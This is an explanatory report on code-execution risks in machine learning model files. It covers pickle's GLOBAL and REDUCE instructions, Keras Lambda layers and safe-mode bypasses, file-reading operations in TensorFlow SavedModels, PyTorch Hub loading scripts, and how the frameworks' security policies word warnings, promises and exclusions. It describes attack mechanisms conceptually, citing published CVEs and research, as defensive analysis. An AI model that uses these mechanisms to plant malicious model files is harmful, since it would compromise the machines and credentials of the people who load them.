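# Security of machine learning frameworks and the trust placed in their security documentation

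## Background: what a saved model contains and what loading it does

A machine learning framework is a software library for building, training and running machine learning models. TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost are among the most widely used. Training a model can take a lot of time and money, so people save trained models as files and share them, often through model hubs, which are websites such as Hugging Face where users publish and download models. Some model files can run code on the computer that opens them. The frameworks' developers warn about this in their documentation, and some offer loading options meant to reduce the danger. How much engineers can rely on these warnings and options depends on what a model file contains and what the framework does when it loads one.

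Nearly all of this happens in Python. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 survey by the data science platform Kaggle in which 88.3% of practitioners named Python as their main programming language. Several frameworks adopted pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects, because it was already there and could save almost anything.

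### A small model, saved and reloaded

In the Keras guide *Save, serialize, and export models*, Kovelamudi and Chollet build a small model that takes 32 numbers and returns one. Its single layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, so the model has 33 numbers to learn. They train it on 128 rows of random numbers, so it learns nothing useful, but the example only needs a model to save. They save it with one call under the name `my_model.keras` and rebuild it with one call to `load_model`. Then they give both copies the same inputs and check that the outputs match.

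The `.keras` file is an ordinary zip archive with three parts. A text file in JSON, a common notation for structured data, records the model's layers and how they connect. A separate file holds the weights in HDF5, a format for large arrays of numbers. A short metadata file records details such as the Keras version. The archive also keeps the training settings, in this case the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the loss (the measure of error it tries to reduce). Keras also saves the optimizer's state so that training can resume where it stopped. That state can take up more room than the model. According to PyTorch's tutorial *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), a checkpoint, meaning a snapshot from which training can resume, is often two to three times the size of the model alone.

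Most of what matters for security is in the structure file. Its entries name a Python module, a class in that module, and the arguments for building an object of that class. Kovelamudi and Chollet show the entry for a regularizer, a penalty that keeps weights small. It lists the module `keras.regularizers`, the class `L1`, and one argument, a strength of about 0.005. To load the model, Keras looks up each class by name, calls it with the stored arguments, and copies the saved weights into the new layers. Rebuilding objects in memory from a saved file is called deserialization.

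Loading a model always runs some code. This is usually harmless, because the code is part of Keras and already on the user's machine, and the file only selects which parts of it to run. If a developer has written a custom layer, the `.keras` file does not include its Python code, so whoever loads the model has to supply the definition. The exception is the Lambda layer, which can store a Python function in the file. The loading call described in Keras' *Whole model saving & loading* has a `safe_mode` option, on by default, that is meant to refuse such layers.

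PyTorch users can save a model in two ways. Inkawhich recommends saving only the `state_dict`, a dictionary that maps each layer to its weights. To load it, the user first builds the model from its Python class and then copies the weights in. The other way is to save and restore the entire model object, with one call for each. This takes less code, but the file stores a path to the code that defines the class rather than the class itself, so loading can fail if someone has reorganized that code. Both methods write a pickle, so even a `state_dict` file, meant to hold just numbers, is inert only if an honest person wrote it or the loading function restricts what the file can do.

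### Why reading a pickle can run code

Pickle must handle nearly any Python object, including objects from libraries its developers have never seen, so it saves instructions for rebuilding the object. Comments in Python's source code describe a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine". This machine is a small interpreter inside Python that runs each instruction in the file once, in order, until it reaches one called STOP. Most instructions put objects on a stack or take them off, and a numbered store called the memo holds objects that the machine will need again. To rebuild a list of three numbers, the machine puts the numbers on the stack, gathers them into a list and stops. It then returns the object on top of the stack as the result.

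There are no loops or conditions in this language, and the same comments add that there are "no function calls". Further down, the comments document two instructions that together make one:

1. GLOBAL carries the name of a module and the name of something in it. The machine imports the module and puts the named class or function on the stack.
2. REDUCE takes a function and a set of arguments off the stack, calls the function with those arguments, and puts the result in their place.

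Legitimate pickle files rely on function calls during loading. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a safer way to load pickled models, gives the example of a library whose tensors (arrays of numbers) are stored in a separate weights file. The library's author adds a `__reduce__` method to the tensor class, which returns the filename and a function that reads weights from a file. On saving, pickle records the function's name and the filename. On loading, the pickle machine calls the function with that filename to restore the tensor.

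The pickle machine does not check whether a function named in the file has anything to do with rebuilding an object. According to the manual page for Python's *pickle*, unpickling will, by default, import any class or function that the file names. An attacker can therefore write a file that names a function for running operating-system commands and supplies a command as its argument. Loading the file gives the attacker arbitrary code execution, which is the ability to run code of their choice on the victim's machine. The attacker doesn't have to put a program in the file, because pickle saves functions by name, without their code. Python's standard library, which comes with every normal installation, already contains functions that start other programs.

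The call happens while the loading function is still reading the file, before it returns anything. If an engineer loads the file to inspect the model, the call has already happened by the time they can look. The remaining instructions can still build a working model, so the engineer may notice nothing unusual.

Up to version 2.2, Python had a partial check that made REDUCE refuse most functions unless a developer had marked them as safe for unpickling. Python's developers removed the check in version 2.3, and the source comments describe the change as "the abandonment of any pretense that it might be safe" to load pickles from untrusted parties. Nobody had done a security analysis good enough to support a promise of safety, and the developers saw no use that would justify doing one. A programmer can still replace the step that looks up names with one that consults an allowlist and refuses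 any name not on it. PyTorch's weights-only loading works on this principle.

Python's manual recommends JSON as a safer choice for untrusted data because reading it "does not in itself create an arbitrary code execution vulnerability". The qualifier "in itself" matters because, although a JSON reader only returns data such as text, numbers, lists and dictionaries, a framework may then treat some of that text as the names of things to import and call, as Keras does. In that case, the safety of loading the file depends on which names the framework accepts.

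Pickle is still widely used. Kellas and colleagues checked the formats of models on Hugging Face at ten points over about two years, counting repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. At the last point, in March 2025, about 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories contained a pickle. Many of these also offered the same model in SafeTensors, a format Hugging Face released in 2022 that stores weights but nothing executable. Repositories with only pickles still had more than 400 million downloads a month.

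### Two distinctions between formats

Digregorio and colleagues ask two things about each format: what the file contains, and how it represents the model.

Digregorio and colleagues distinguish self-contained files from the rest. A self-contained file holds everything needed to restore the whole model with a single loading call. Other files hold only the weights or only the configuration, and the user has to get the model's definition from somewhere else. Such files tend to be safer to open, but Digregorio and colleagues point out that part of the risk moves to the code that defines the model, so a user who downloads the weights from a stranger and then runs the same stranger's Python code to define the model is no safer.

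They classify formats by representation as either code-based, which save the model's code objects directly, as pickle does, or data-based, which describe the model's structure declaratively, as a JSON file does. The table groups the main formats of the five frameworks, largely following their classification. Joblib and cloudpickle are variants of pickle. Skops is a library for saving scikit-learn models, and ONNX is a framework-neutral format that reduces a model to a graph of predefined operations. The last column gives the developers' intention, which the software has not always met.

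| Framework | Format | Contents | Representation | Arbitrary code possible by design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | `.keras` | Whole model | Data (JSON), plus any saved Lambda code | Only with safe mode off |
| Keras | `.h5` (legacy) | Whole model | Data (HDF5), plus any saved Lambda code | Yes; safe mode covers it only since Keras 3.11.3 |
| Keras | `.weights.h5` | Weights | Data (HDF5) | No |
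| TensorFlow | SavedModel | Whole model | Data (graph of operations) | Yes |
| TensorFlow | Training checkpoint | Weights | Data | No |
| PyTorch | Entire model | Whole model | Code (pickle) | Yes |
| PyTorch | `state_dict` | Weights | Code (pickle) | Only without weights-only loading |
| scikit-learn | pickle, joblib, cloudpickle | Whole model | Code (pickle) | Yes |
| scikit-learn | skops | Whole model | Data (JSON) | No; the user must approve unfamiliar types |
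| scikit-learn | ONNX | Model for prediction only | Data (graph of operations) | No |
| XGBoost | JSON or UBJSON | Trees, without some training settings | Data | No |
| XGBoost | pickle | Trees and training settings | Code (pickle) | Yes |

A model file described as "self-contained" may still depend on code outside the file. A pickled PyTorch model restores in one call only if its class is available on the machine that loads it, and a `.keras` file has the same limit for custom layers. According to scikit-learn's *Model persistence*, loading a pickle or skops file requires the same packages, in the same versions, as on the machine that trained the model. ONNX avoids this requirement and doesn't need Python, but the original Python object cannot be recovered, and the converter does not support every scikit-learn model.

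SavedModel, TensorFlow's own format, comes closest to a self-contained file. It is a folder with one file for the graph of operations, a subfolder for the weights and another for extras such as vocabulary lists. When a developer saves a model, TensorFlow traces the Python functions, records the operations they perform and discards the Python. TensorFlow's official guide, *Using the SavedModel format*, describes the result as "a complete TensorFlow program" that runs without the code that built it. Digregorio and colleagues class this format as data-based, which is correct by their definition, but the data is a program. Their label describes only how a file is written, so an engineer cannot tell from it what the file can do once a framework acts on it.

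XGBoost models are simpler to save because they are all collections of decision trees. The library already has the code to run a tree, so the file only has to list the branching points and values. XGBoost's *Introduction to Model IO* distinguishes the model from the hyperparameters, the settings that govern training. The default format since version 2.1.0 has been UBJSON, a binary form of JSON. The JSON formats leave out some of the settings needed to resume training, such as the maximum depth of a tree. According to Digregorio and colleagues, the developers recommend pickle when users also need those settings, for example when several machines share the training. Loading a pickle file can run arbitrary code, so this reintroduces a risk that XGBoost otherwise avoids.

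### What the attacker controls

Digregorio and colleagues assume an attacker who can only create, alter and distribute model files. The attacker has no earlier access to the victim's machine and cannot influence its configuration or the options the victim passes to the loading function. The victim has a framework installed, gets a file from outside and loads it. The file might come from a public hub, where it passes for a legitimate model, or arrive by email or shared storage. Kellas and colleagues make much the same assumptions and also explicitly assume that the framework itself is benign and only the file is malicious.

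Code from the file runs inside the victim's own Python process, with the victim's permissions. On a laptop, it can usually reach the person's documents and saved access keys. On a training server, it may reach the company's data and cloud accounts. Researchers have found malicious pickles on Hugging Face that steal credentials, and others that open a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker can type commands from elsewhere. The code can also run after loading. Kellas and colleagues consider a file that loads quietly and replaces one of the model's methods with the attacker's function, which runs when the engineer first uses the model.

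All this is separate from the problem of a model with corrupted predictions. By tampering with training data or weights, an attacker can produce an image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs but fails whenever a chosen mark appears. Even the safest file format preserves such a backdoor, because it consists of numbers that a correct loader restores exactly. Conversely, a file that gives an attacker control of the machine may contain a model with excellent predictions, so testing the model's accuracy would not reveal the attack. Kellas and colleagues therefore exclude corrupted weights from their threat model and leave them to other defences.

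A flaw in a framework's loading code may receive a CVE number, which identifies its entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Scanners and update tools use the catalogue to warn people who run affected versions. Most entries have a CVSS severity score from 0 to 10, where 7.0 to 8.9 counts as high. Google gave 7.3 to CVE-2025-1550, a flaw in Keras's model loading that Digregorio and colleagues reported. The base score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much damage would follow, but it does not measure whether anyone has exploited it.

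## Layers and operations that carry code inside a model

For most layers, a model file needs only a class name and some settings. When a developer needs a step for which the framework has no ready-made class, several frameworks let the model file determine what the step does, either by storing a function or by naming one for the loading program to find and call.

Rescaling inputs is a typical use of such layers. Image files usually record brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, while many image models are trained on values between 0 and 1, so someone has to divide by 255 before every prediction. If the division is in a separate script, a colleague who receives only the model may leave it out, and the model will then give poor predictions without any error message. A developer can avoid this by making the division the model's first layer. In Keras, this takes one line that wraps a function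 returning x / 255 in a Lambda layer.

In the official documentation page *Lambda layer*, Keras' developers recommend the layer for simple operations and quick experiments, and their example squares its input. But the layer accepts Python functions in general, including ones that open files or contact a server. According to the CERT Coordination Center's public warning, *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024), users may assume that a loaded model runs only the code it needs to compute a prediction. The warning includes the identifier CVE-2024-3660, although Google does not regard the behaviour as a vulnerability.

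### How Keras saves and rebuilds a Lambda layer

A lambda is a short function without a name. When a developer puts one in a Lambda layer, Keras stores the function's code in the model file. The steps below are based on Keras's source code and the excerpts from version 3.14 that the security company Corgea published.

1. Python compiles the function to bytecode, the compact instructions that its interpreter runs. For the rescaling function these are roughly: fetch x, fetch 255, divide, return the result.
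2. On saving, Keras packs the bytecode into a string of bytes with marshal, a Python module that can store compiled code.
3. A JSON file can hold only text, so Keras converts the bytes to base64, an encoding that writes binary data as ordinary letters, digits and symbols.
4. Keras puts this text in the layer's entry in the structure file, under the label `__lambda__`, along with the function's default arguments and any values it captured from the code around it.
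5. On loading, Keras finds the label. With safe mode on, it should stop there with an error. Otherwise it turns the text back into bytes, unpacks the bytecode with marshal and wraps it in a new Python function.

At this point Keras has a callable function but has not yet called it. The file for what Keras calls a Functional model records which layer feeds which, and Keras restores those connections by calling the layers again. Calling a Lambda layer calls its function, so the function runs before `load_model` returns, according to *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025), by the security company JFrog. *Machine Learning Models are Code* (2023), by the security company HiddenLayer, reports a test on a model in the older HDF5 format. Researchers added a Lambda layer that prints a message, and loading the file was enough to print it.

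HiddenLayer also found a file uploaded to VirusTotal, a malware-checking website, on Christmas Day 2022. Its Lambda layer imported Python's operating-system module, printed the word "INFECTED" and returned its input unchanged, so it would not have affected the model's predictions. The researchers thought that someone was probably testing antivirus products.

Stored bytecode also causes problems for honest users. Its instructions can change between Python versions. The rebuilt function also looks up names in one of Keras's own modules instead of the script where the developer wrote it, so it will fail if it relied on an import at the top of that script. The Keras developers describe the method as "fundamentally non-portable and potentially unsafe" and advise users to load such layers only in the environment that saved them. The Keras 2 version of this warning omits "and potentially unsafe",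 so an engineer reading that passage would have learned about a compatibility problem but not a security risk.

When a developer saves a lambda, current versions of Keras also show a warning that it is unsafe and a recommendation to use named functions instead. Only the person saving the model sees this warning. Someone who downloads the file sees the error from step 5, with a mention of the risk of arbitrary code execution followed by instructions for turning safe mode off if they trust the source.

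### Functions that the file only names

If the developer writes the rescaling step as a named Python function, the same Lambda layer stores the function's name and module but no bytecode. On loading, Keras fetches the function from the user's own machine, so loading fails unless the user has a copy in a module of the same name.

Such a file contains no code, but an attacker can edit it to name a different function. The same weakness makes pickle dangerous, though here the file contains only JSON. According to JFrog, before Keras 3.9, released in March 2025, a Lambda layer could refer to a function from any module available on the victim's machine. Keras always passed the layer's input as the first argument, and the file had to give every other argument by name. Many functions fail under those conditions, but JFrog's researchers found a standard one that worked and allowed them to run arbitrary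 commands. Keras now restricts which modules the function may come from, and its developers had to extend this restriction several times as they repaired safe mode.

A registered custom layer gives the model file less influence over which code runs. The developer writes a Python class for the layer and registers it with Keras under a name such as `my_package>Rescale`. The file stores that name and the layer's settings, in this case the number 255. Keras does not save the class's code, so recipients must supply it themselves. An attacker who can edit only the model file could change 255 to another number and ruin the predictions, but the layer would still run the code that the recipient installed.

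This protection depends on the class treating its settings as data. The DistributionLambda layer in TensorFlow Probability, a companion library for models that work with probability distributions, does not do this. The layer takes a function that turns the previous layer's output into a distribution, such as a bell curve. To load a model with this layer, the user passes the DistributionLambda class from the genuine library to the loading call, as with other custom layers. But the model file stores the function as base64 text, which the library decodes and passes to pickle on loading.

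HiddenLayer's *Deserialization of untrusted data leading to arbitrary code execution* (2024), an advisory dated 11 July, describes a test of the flaw. The company's researchers built a small model from examples in the library's code comments and replaced the stored text with a pickle that printed a message. When they loaded the file, the message appeared. They gave the flaw a CVSS score of 7.8 and listed version 0.7 and all later versions as affected, with no fixed version. The attacker's code runs slightly earlier than it would in a Keras Lambda layer, because pickle can make the attacker's call while it is still reading the text, whereas marshal only rebuilds a function, which does nothing until Keras calls it.

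TensorFlow's developers had seen the general problem. They write in the documentation for *tfp.layers.util.serialize_function*, a related tool in the same library, that converting Python functions to and from bytecode "is unsafe". They add that the tool imitates Keras's Lambda layer, and that storing bytecode and storing a name are both "brittle". The DistributionLambda case shows why it is hard to judge a custom layer by where its code came from. A user could install the official library, supply the official class and still run an attacker's code, because the class was written to accept code from the file.

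### TensorFlow operations that reach files and the network

A SavedModel stores a graph of operations, whereas a Lambda layer stores a Python function. Keras 2 could also save models with Lambda layers in the SavedModel format, and the CERT Coordination Center points out that safe mode did not check those files. HiddenLayer's researchers looked for a way to run Python from the graph itself and did not find one. TensorFlow's `tf.py_function` operation calls a Python function, but they report that it works only inside the program that created it and is lost when the model is saved.

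Most operations in the graph perform arithmetic on tensors, but some can access files without Python. `ReadFile` returns the contents of a file, `WriteFile` writes one, and `MatchingFiles` lists the files whose names match a pattern. Saving the model preserves all three operations.

These operations have ordinary uses. JFrog's *TensorFlow SavedModel with malicious operators* gives the example of a model that reads its input from a file path the user supplies. Finding `ReadFile` in a graph is therefore little evidence that the model is malicious. An inspector has to trace whether the path comes from the user or whether the model's maker wrote it into the graph, for example to read a password file.

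HiddenLayer built several models to see what an attacker could do. One read a file on the user's machine and returned its contents as the prediction. Another wrote a file while appearing only to add 2 to its input. Returning a whole file is often impractical because many online services report only the predicted category, so the researchers also built a version of a well-known image model that leaked a file piece by piece through its predictions for particular pictures. Writing files can give an attacker full control of the machine, because they can overwrite a script or program that will run later.

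TensorFlow's developers acknowledge this in their security policy, which tells users to "assume that the TensorFlow process effectively executes arbitrary code" when they load an untrusted graph. The policy also describes a less obvious attack through the weights. Some models build file paths from text stored among their saved values. Anyone who can alter such a model's checkpoint can make it read or write a different file, even though the graph is genuine and the checkpoint contains no operations.

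A scanner can search a graph for `ReadFile` and `WriteFile` by name. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My model is malware to you*, looked for less conspicuous functions that could do similar work. They began by identifying the functions in TensorFlow 2.15.0 that are persistent, meaning that TensorFlow saves them as part of the model, and found 1,083. They then used large language models to classify what these functions could do, and arrived at five main capabilities. With 20 of the functions they built five basic attack steps, and from these, four complete attacks:

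- leaking a file
- exposing the victim's IP address
- running arbitrary code
- opening a command shell on the victim's machine

Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and ModelScan, a widely used scanner, did not detect any of the four attacks. The researchers reported the results to Google, Hugging Face and ModelScan. The figure of 1,083 counts functions that survive saving. Most of these may be harmless, and the attacks used 20 of them. The researchers built the four attacks themselves, so the results show what is possible, but not how often such attacks occur.

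Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, made a similar search of TensorFlow 2.18.0. They started from the premise that malware needs four abilities: reading files, writing files, sending data over a network and receiving it. They had a language model search the source code for persistent functions with any of these as a side effect, and checked by hand the examples they published. One function on their list reads a file of records to build a dataset, and another reads a text file to fill a lookup table. A printing function can append its output to a file, and a debugging function can send data to another computer. Others belong to TensorFlow's tools for dividing work among several machines, which need a network.

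All of these have legitimate uses, and TensorFlow could not easily remove them without breaking models that use them. Nabeel and Starov argue that scanners miss them by checking only for names already known to be suspicious, rather than analyzing what each function can do with its arguments.

They also published two toy models, one that sends a file to an outside server and one that fetches a program and saves it where the machine will later run it. As printed, both use `tf.py_function`, which HiddenLayer found is lost when a model is saved, so they may not work unchanged on another machine. The list of functions does not depend on these examples, and neither do the earlier results of Zhu and colleagues.

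### PyTorch Hub's loading script

PyTorch Hub runs the publisher's code as part of loading a model. The publisher adds a Python script, `hubconf.py`, to a GitHub repository. The script lists the packages that the model needs and defines one or more entry points, which are ordinary Python functions. A typical entry point builds a model, loads its weights and returns it. The user calls `torch.hub.load` with the repository and entry point names, and PyTorch downloads the repository, imports the script and calls the function. PyTorch's *torch.hub* (2025) describes this as "importing the package as if it was installed".

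The script can do anything a Python program can do. Weights-only loading does not protect against it, because that restricts only pickles and the script is not in one. (The script is also not TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a program inside the model file.) PyTorch's team keeps an official list of models, but Digregorio and colleagues point out that `torch.hub.load` accepts any public repository, listed or not, and that PyTorch Hub neither scans the code nor checks its integrity.

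PyTorch's `torch.hub.load` used to run a repository's code without asking for confirmation. The developers acknowledged that the function "assumes that the user trusts the repo" in *torch.hub security improvement*, the change that added a `trust_repo` setting. PyTorch 1.12 introduced the setting, and at first its default only warned users that they would have to approve repositories in future. The default is now "check", which asks for confirmation unless the repository is on a list of trusted ones saved on the user's machine.

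The prompt makes clear that the user has a decision to make, but it doesn't help much with that decision because it gives no information about what the code does. The list also appears to record repositories rather than particular versions of them. If so, an engineer who approved a repository last year will get no new prompt when the owner, or someone who has broken into the owner's account, changes the script.

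The same setting applies to `torch.hub.list` and `torch.hub.help`, which show a repository's entry points and their descriptions. PyTorch has to import the repository's script to find this information, so even listing the available models runs the repository's code.

### Code that runs at loading and code that runs at prediction

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) divides the use of a model into loading, inference (turning inputs into predictions) and training. An attacker's code can run in any of these phases, and the phase in which it runs determines what an engineer can safely do with a file they don't yet trust.

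Keras Lambda layers, DistributionLambda and pickles can all run code when loaded, so an engineer should not load a file containing them just to inspect it. For a `.keras` file, JFrog's *Keras model with Lambda Layers containing malicious code* recommends unpacking the zip archive, finding any Lambda layers in the structure file, decoding the base64 text and decompiling the bytecode into something like source code. The engineer can then read the function without loading the file or calling the function. This takes some skill with Python, and a function that calls other functions may still be hard to follow.

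The published attacks on SavedModel mostly run when the model makes a prediction. HiddenLayer's models and those of Nabeel and Starov have the harmful operations in the function that computes the output, and Digregorio and colleagues describe the attacks of Zhu and colleagues in the same way. On its SavedModel page, JFrog says the danger arises on loading. But its own examples also put the file operations in the function that computes the output, and its instructions for inspecting a suspicious SavedModel begin by loading it, which would be unsafe if loading triggered the attack. These examples therefore seem to run at prediction. That does not make loading safe in general, and TensorFlow's developers make no exception for loading in their warning.

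Code that runs at prediction time can be hard to detect by testing a model before use. An engineer might load a SavedModel on an isolated machine, see nothing unusual and move it to a server that holds real data and passwords, where the first prediction triggers the attack. Running a few predictions during the test would catch an attack that runs every time. It would probably miss one like that in HiddenLayer's image model, which returned the file's contents only for particular pictures.

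Many defences also cover only loading. PickleBall, the safer way to load pickles that Kellas and colleagues proposed, limits what a file can do while the framework reads it, but not what the model does afterwards. Digregorio and colleagues built RE-MOAT to cover the later phases too. It records the requests a running model makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting a program, and compares them with the few that each phase normally needs. They ran it on 31 demonstration attacks, including four from Zhu and colleagues, and on 77,974 models from Hugging Face, and reported no missed attacks and no false alarms. However, RE-MOAT can detect only what a model does while it is being monitored, so a model that attacks only on a particular input will look harmless until it receives that input.

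## What the frameworks' security documents say about model files

Developers write about dangerous model files in security policies, reference pages and error messages. Most projects have a security policy, usually a file called SECURITY.md next to the source code, with advice on using the software safely and instructions for reporting flaws. Reference pages describe each function and its options, and error messages appear when a function rejects a file.

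The frameworks' security documents contain warnings, promises and exclusions. In a warning, developers describe a danger and leave the reader to avoid it. In a promise, they describe some use of the software as safe. In an exclusion, they state that they will not treat a certain kind of problem as a vulnerability. Exclusions are mainly for researchers who might report flaws, but they also affect users. Developers have little reason to fix a problem they have excluded or to request a CVE number for it, and without that number, scanners that rely on CVE numbers will not flag the problem. Several projects put all three kinds of statement under one heading, which makes them easy to confuse.

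### Warnings

TensorFlow's developers say that models are programs, so "using untrusted models or graphs is equivalent to running untrusted code". They therefore tell users to assume that an untrusted graph can run anything. The risk from a checkpoint, they say, depends on what the surrounding code or graph does with the saved values. They advise anyone who has to run an untrusted model to use a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the program can reach. They know of no good way to detect a malicious model, graph or checkpoint, so they do not suggest scanning the file instead.

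The same policy warns about TensorFlow's server, which lets several machines share the work of running a model. The server accepts connections from anywhere and runs any graph it receives without checking it. Anyone who can reach the server over the network can therefore run code with the permissions of the person who started it, even if nobody has downloaded a model file.

PyTorch's *Security Policy*, in the version shipped with PyTorch 2.6, makes the same comparison between models and programs and gives a similar warning about the features that connect several machines. The developers recommend that publishers distribute a model's weights separately from its Python code, and that users check who wrote the code. They also write "do not run any pip installed package". Pip is Python's standard installer, and many people use it to install PyTorch itself, so the developers presumably meant that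 users should not run just any package.

TensorFlow's policy does not define an untrusted model. PyTorch's developers define the term to include models by unknown developers and models that use data from unknown sources. A footnote cites research on data poisoning, or tampering with training data to corrupt a model's behaviour. Read literally, the definition covers every model whose maker has not disclosed the training data, however well known the maker is. It also combines two dangers that call for different precautions. A sandbox can stop a file from taking over the machine, but it cannot stop a model from giving wrong answers.

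The *Security Policy* of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, uses the same definition but gives slightly stricter advice. PyTorch's developers tell users to "prefer" a sandbox for untrusted models, while llama.cpp's developers tell them "always" to use one. They do so even though llama.cpp's own file format stores weights and settings as data and has no equivalent of a pickle's function calls. Evidently they do not think that the format alone makes an untrusted file safe to open.

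Keras's policy is much less direct about model files. *Security Awareness for users on Security Policy* (Joyce, 2024) added 61 lines to it in February 2024. The new text has headings for untrusted inputs, data privacy, untrusted networks and servers shared by several customers, but none for untrusted models. It does not mention Lambda layers, safe mode or the `.keras` format. Much of the advice on inputs concerns prompt injection (hiding instructions in the text given to a language model), which has little to do with the danger of opening a model file.

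Joyce's text includes some warnings about model files, but under other headings. The part on untrusted networks advises users to check the hash of any downloaded file against a known good value. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, so a match shows that the file has not changed since the value was recorded, but not that the original was harmless. The clearest warning is in the part on shared servers, which says that people who share models must understand that "they will essentially be running code provided by other users". This applies equally to an engineer who downloads a model to a laptop, but that engineer would have little reason to read advice on running a server for several customers.

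Several of these passages match llama.cpp's policy almost word for word, so the projects may have used a common template. If so, Keras's version lacks the template's heading on untrusted models.

Keras's developers warn about model files more directly in their documentation of the Lambda layer. Scikit-learn's developers put their warning in the guide to saving models, where they advise users to load pickle files only from sources they trust. An engineer who read only the security policies could miss both warnings.

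### Promises

Based on the security history of the libraries involved, TensorFlow's developers consider it safe to read untrusted data in PNG, BMP, GIF, WAV, CSV and three other formats. They recommend a sandbox for all other formats, including JPEG, the usual format for photographs, and every video format. They also write that compiling a model through the recommended functions "should be safe", but they do not extend this to some of the compiler's testing and debugging tools. Neither statement covers loading or running an untrusted model file.

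Keras's promise about model files is on the reference page for its loading function, which TensorFlow also publishes. *tf.keras.models.load_model* defines safe mode as an option for "whether to disallow unsafe lambda deserialization". According to the page, a file may be able to run arbitrary code if the option is off. The option is "only applicable to the Keras v3 model format" (`.keras`).

This definition describes what can happen with safe mode off. With safe mode on, the developers promise only that Keras will refuse saved lambda code, and a file might still run code by some other route. Many readers will infer from the definition that safe mode stops a file from running arbitrary code. The option's name and the fact that it is on by default also suggest more protection than the developers promise.

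*GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3*, a security notice in the public GitHub Advisory Database, shows how far apart the two readings are. It describes safe mode as designed to reject embedded Python code, which matches the narrow reading. The flaw it reports let a file overwrite other files on the victim's machine, even with safe mode on, by misusing components built into Keras, without any embedded Python code.

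Safe mode's limit to one format has also led to a security flaw, described in another GitHub Advisory Database entry, *The Keras Model.load_model method silently ignores safe_mode=True* (2025). When a user requested safe mode for a file in the older `.h5` format, Keras loaded the file without the check and gave no error or warning. The reference page stated that safe mode did not apply to such files, but not that Keras would silently ignore the request. The entry rates the flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10.

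The wording of the definition has hardly changed. TensorFlow's documentation for *tf.keras.saving.load_model* from version 2.12 has the same sentences. At that time the function could also load SavedModels, and readers could learn that safe mode did not cover them only from a single remark about the Keras v3 format. TensorFlow's documentation still had the same sentences in August 2026, although Keras 3.11.3 had by then extended safe mode to `.h5` files.

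PyTorch's developers changed their promise more than once. They introduced weights-only loading in *Add weights_only option to torch.load*, presenting it as a response to pickle's ability to run arbitrary code. The option restricted a file to a short list of types. It was off by default, and the developers wrote that it dealt with an existing complaint only "to some extent".

While weights-only loading was still off by default, the reference page for PyTorch's loading function, *torch.load*, had a long warning about pickle. The developers told users never to load data that might have come from an untrusted source "in an unsafe mode". That phrase implies that there was also a safe mode, and weights-only loading was the only candidate on the page.

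The policy shipped with version 2.6, the release that turned weights-only loading on by default, explicitly describes that option as "secure to our knowledge". The developers rank it below SafeTensors, a format that stores no executable content, which "gives the most safety" but supports the fewest uses. Weights-only loading has a "significantly larger surface of attack", meaning that there are many more places where an attacker might find a flaw. According to the policy, loading an untrusted checkpoint with the option off "MUST never be done".

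"To our knowledge" means that the developers knew of no way past the restriction, not that they had shown there was none. But an engineer with a downloaded checkpoint would probably read the passage as permission to use weights-only loading. The person who reported CVE-2025-32434 read it that way, writing in the GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* entry that the official documentation considers weights-only loading safe and that people therefore use it to protect themselves. This summary omits the qualification, although the reporter had read the policy closely enough to cite it. The reporter had found that a file could run commands even with weights-only loading.

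On 27 October 2025 the PyTorch developer Mikayla Gawarecki committed a change to document the option's limitations in the policy and on the reference page. The same change added a list of limits to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, a longer note on saving and loading:

- Weights-only loading does not guard against denial of service, so a file may still crash the program or exhaust the machine's memory.
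- The developers try to prevent memory corruption during loading, but it "might still be possible". Memory corruption means that a program writes data outside the area set aside for it.
- A file that loads without trouble can still create unexpected objects that corrupt memory when the user's own code handles them.

The note gives an example of the last problem. A sparse tensor saves space by storing only some of its values, together with their positions. If a file contains false positions and the user's code builds a sparse tensor from them, the program may read or write outside the tensor's memory.

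The caveat about memory corruption weakens the earlier promise considerably. Attackers can sometimes use memory corruption to run their own code, which is the danger that weights-only loading is supposed to remove. The new text therefore doesn't rule out a file taking over the machine with the option on. The developers say the option "narrows the surface of remote code execution attacks", a more modest claim than "secure".

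PyTorch's maintainers also shortened the warning on the *torch.load* reference page. The warning for version 2.14 is "Never load data from an untrusted source," the same as for version 2.12. It no longer mentions an unsafe mode, and a link leads to the limits of weights-only loading. Taken literally, the warning forbids loading a stranger's checkpoint even with the weights-only option on, which the 2.6 policy allowed.

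Engineers using somewhat older releases would not have seen the new list of limits in their version's documentation. In PyTorch 2.9.1, the note's source file, *serialization.rst*, describes only the restrictions on what a file may build, call and import.

Skops leaves more of the decision to users, who must approve any type in a file that is not on its built-in list. Protection against unsafe types outside that list therefore depends on whether users can tell from a type's name that it is harmless. PyTorch users must make the same judgment when they extend the allowlist for weights-only loading.

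### Exclusions

TensorFlow's developers recognize problems as vulnerabilities "only when they occur in scenarios that we outline as safe". They list running untrusted models or checkpoints as an example of discouraged use, so they do not count the resulting harm, such as a SavedModel stealing files, as a vulnerability in TensorFlow.

Memory corruption in one of TensorFlow's operations can still count as a vulnerability if an attacker can exploit it through "production-grade, benign models". In that case the attacker controls the data given to the model but not the model itself. The developers ask researchers to demonstrate such a flaw on one of the models published by Alphabet, Google's parent company. They do not count a model bringing down a shared server as a vulnerability, nor a lack of isolation between the server's customers, which they leave to whoever runs the server.

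PyTorch, Keras and llama.cpp have a broader exclusion, worded almost identically, under which no topic in the policy's section on using the software securely counts as a vulnerability. This exclusion is hard to apply because those sections contain different kinds of statement. PyTorch's 2.6 policy puts its promise that weights-only loading is secure in the same section as its warning about untrusted models. Read literally, the policy would therefore not treat a file that defeats weights-only loading as evidence of a vulnerability, even though it describes such loading as secure.

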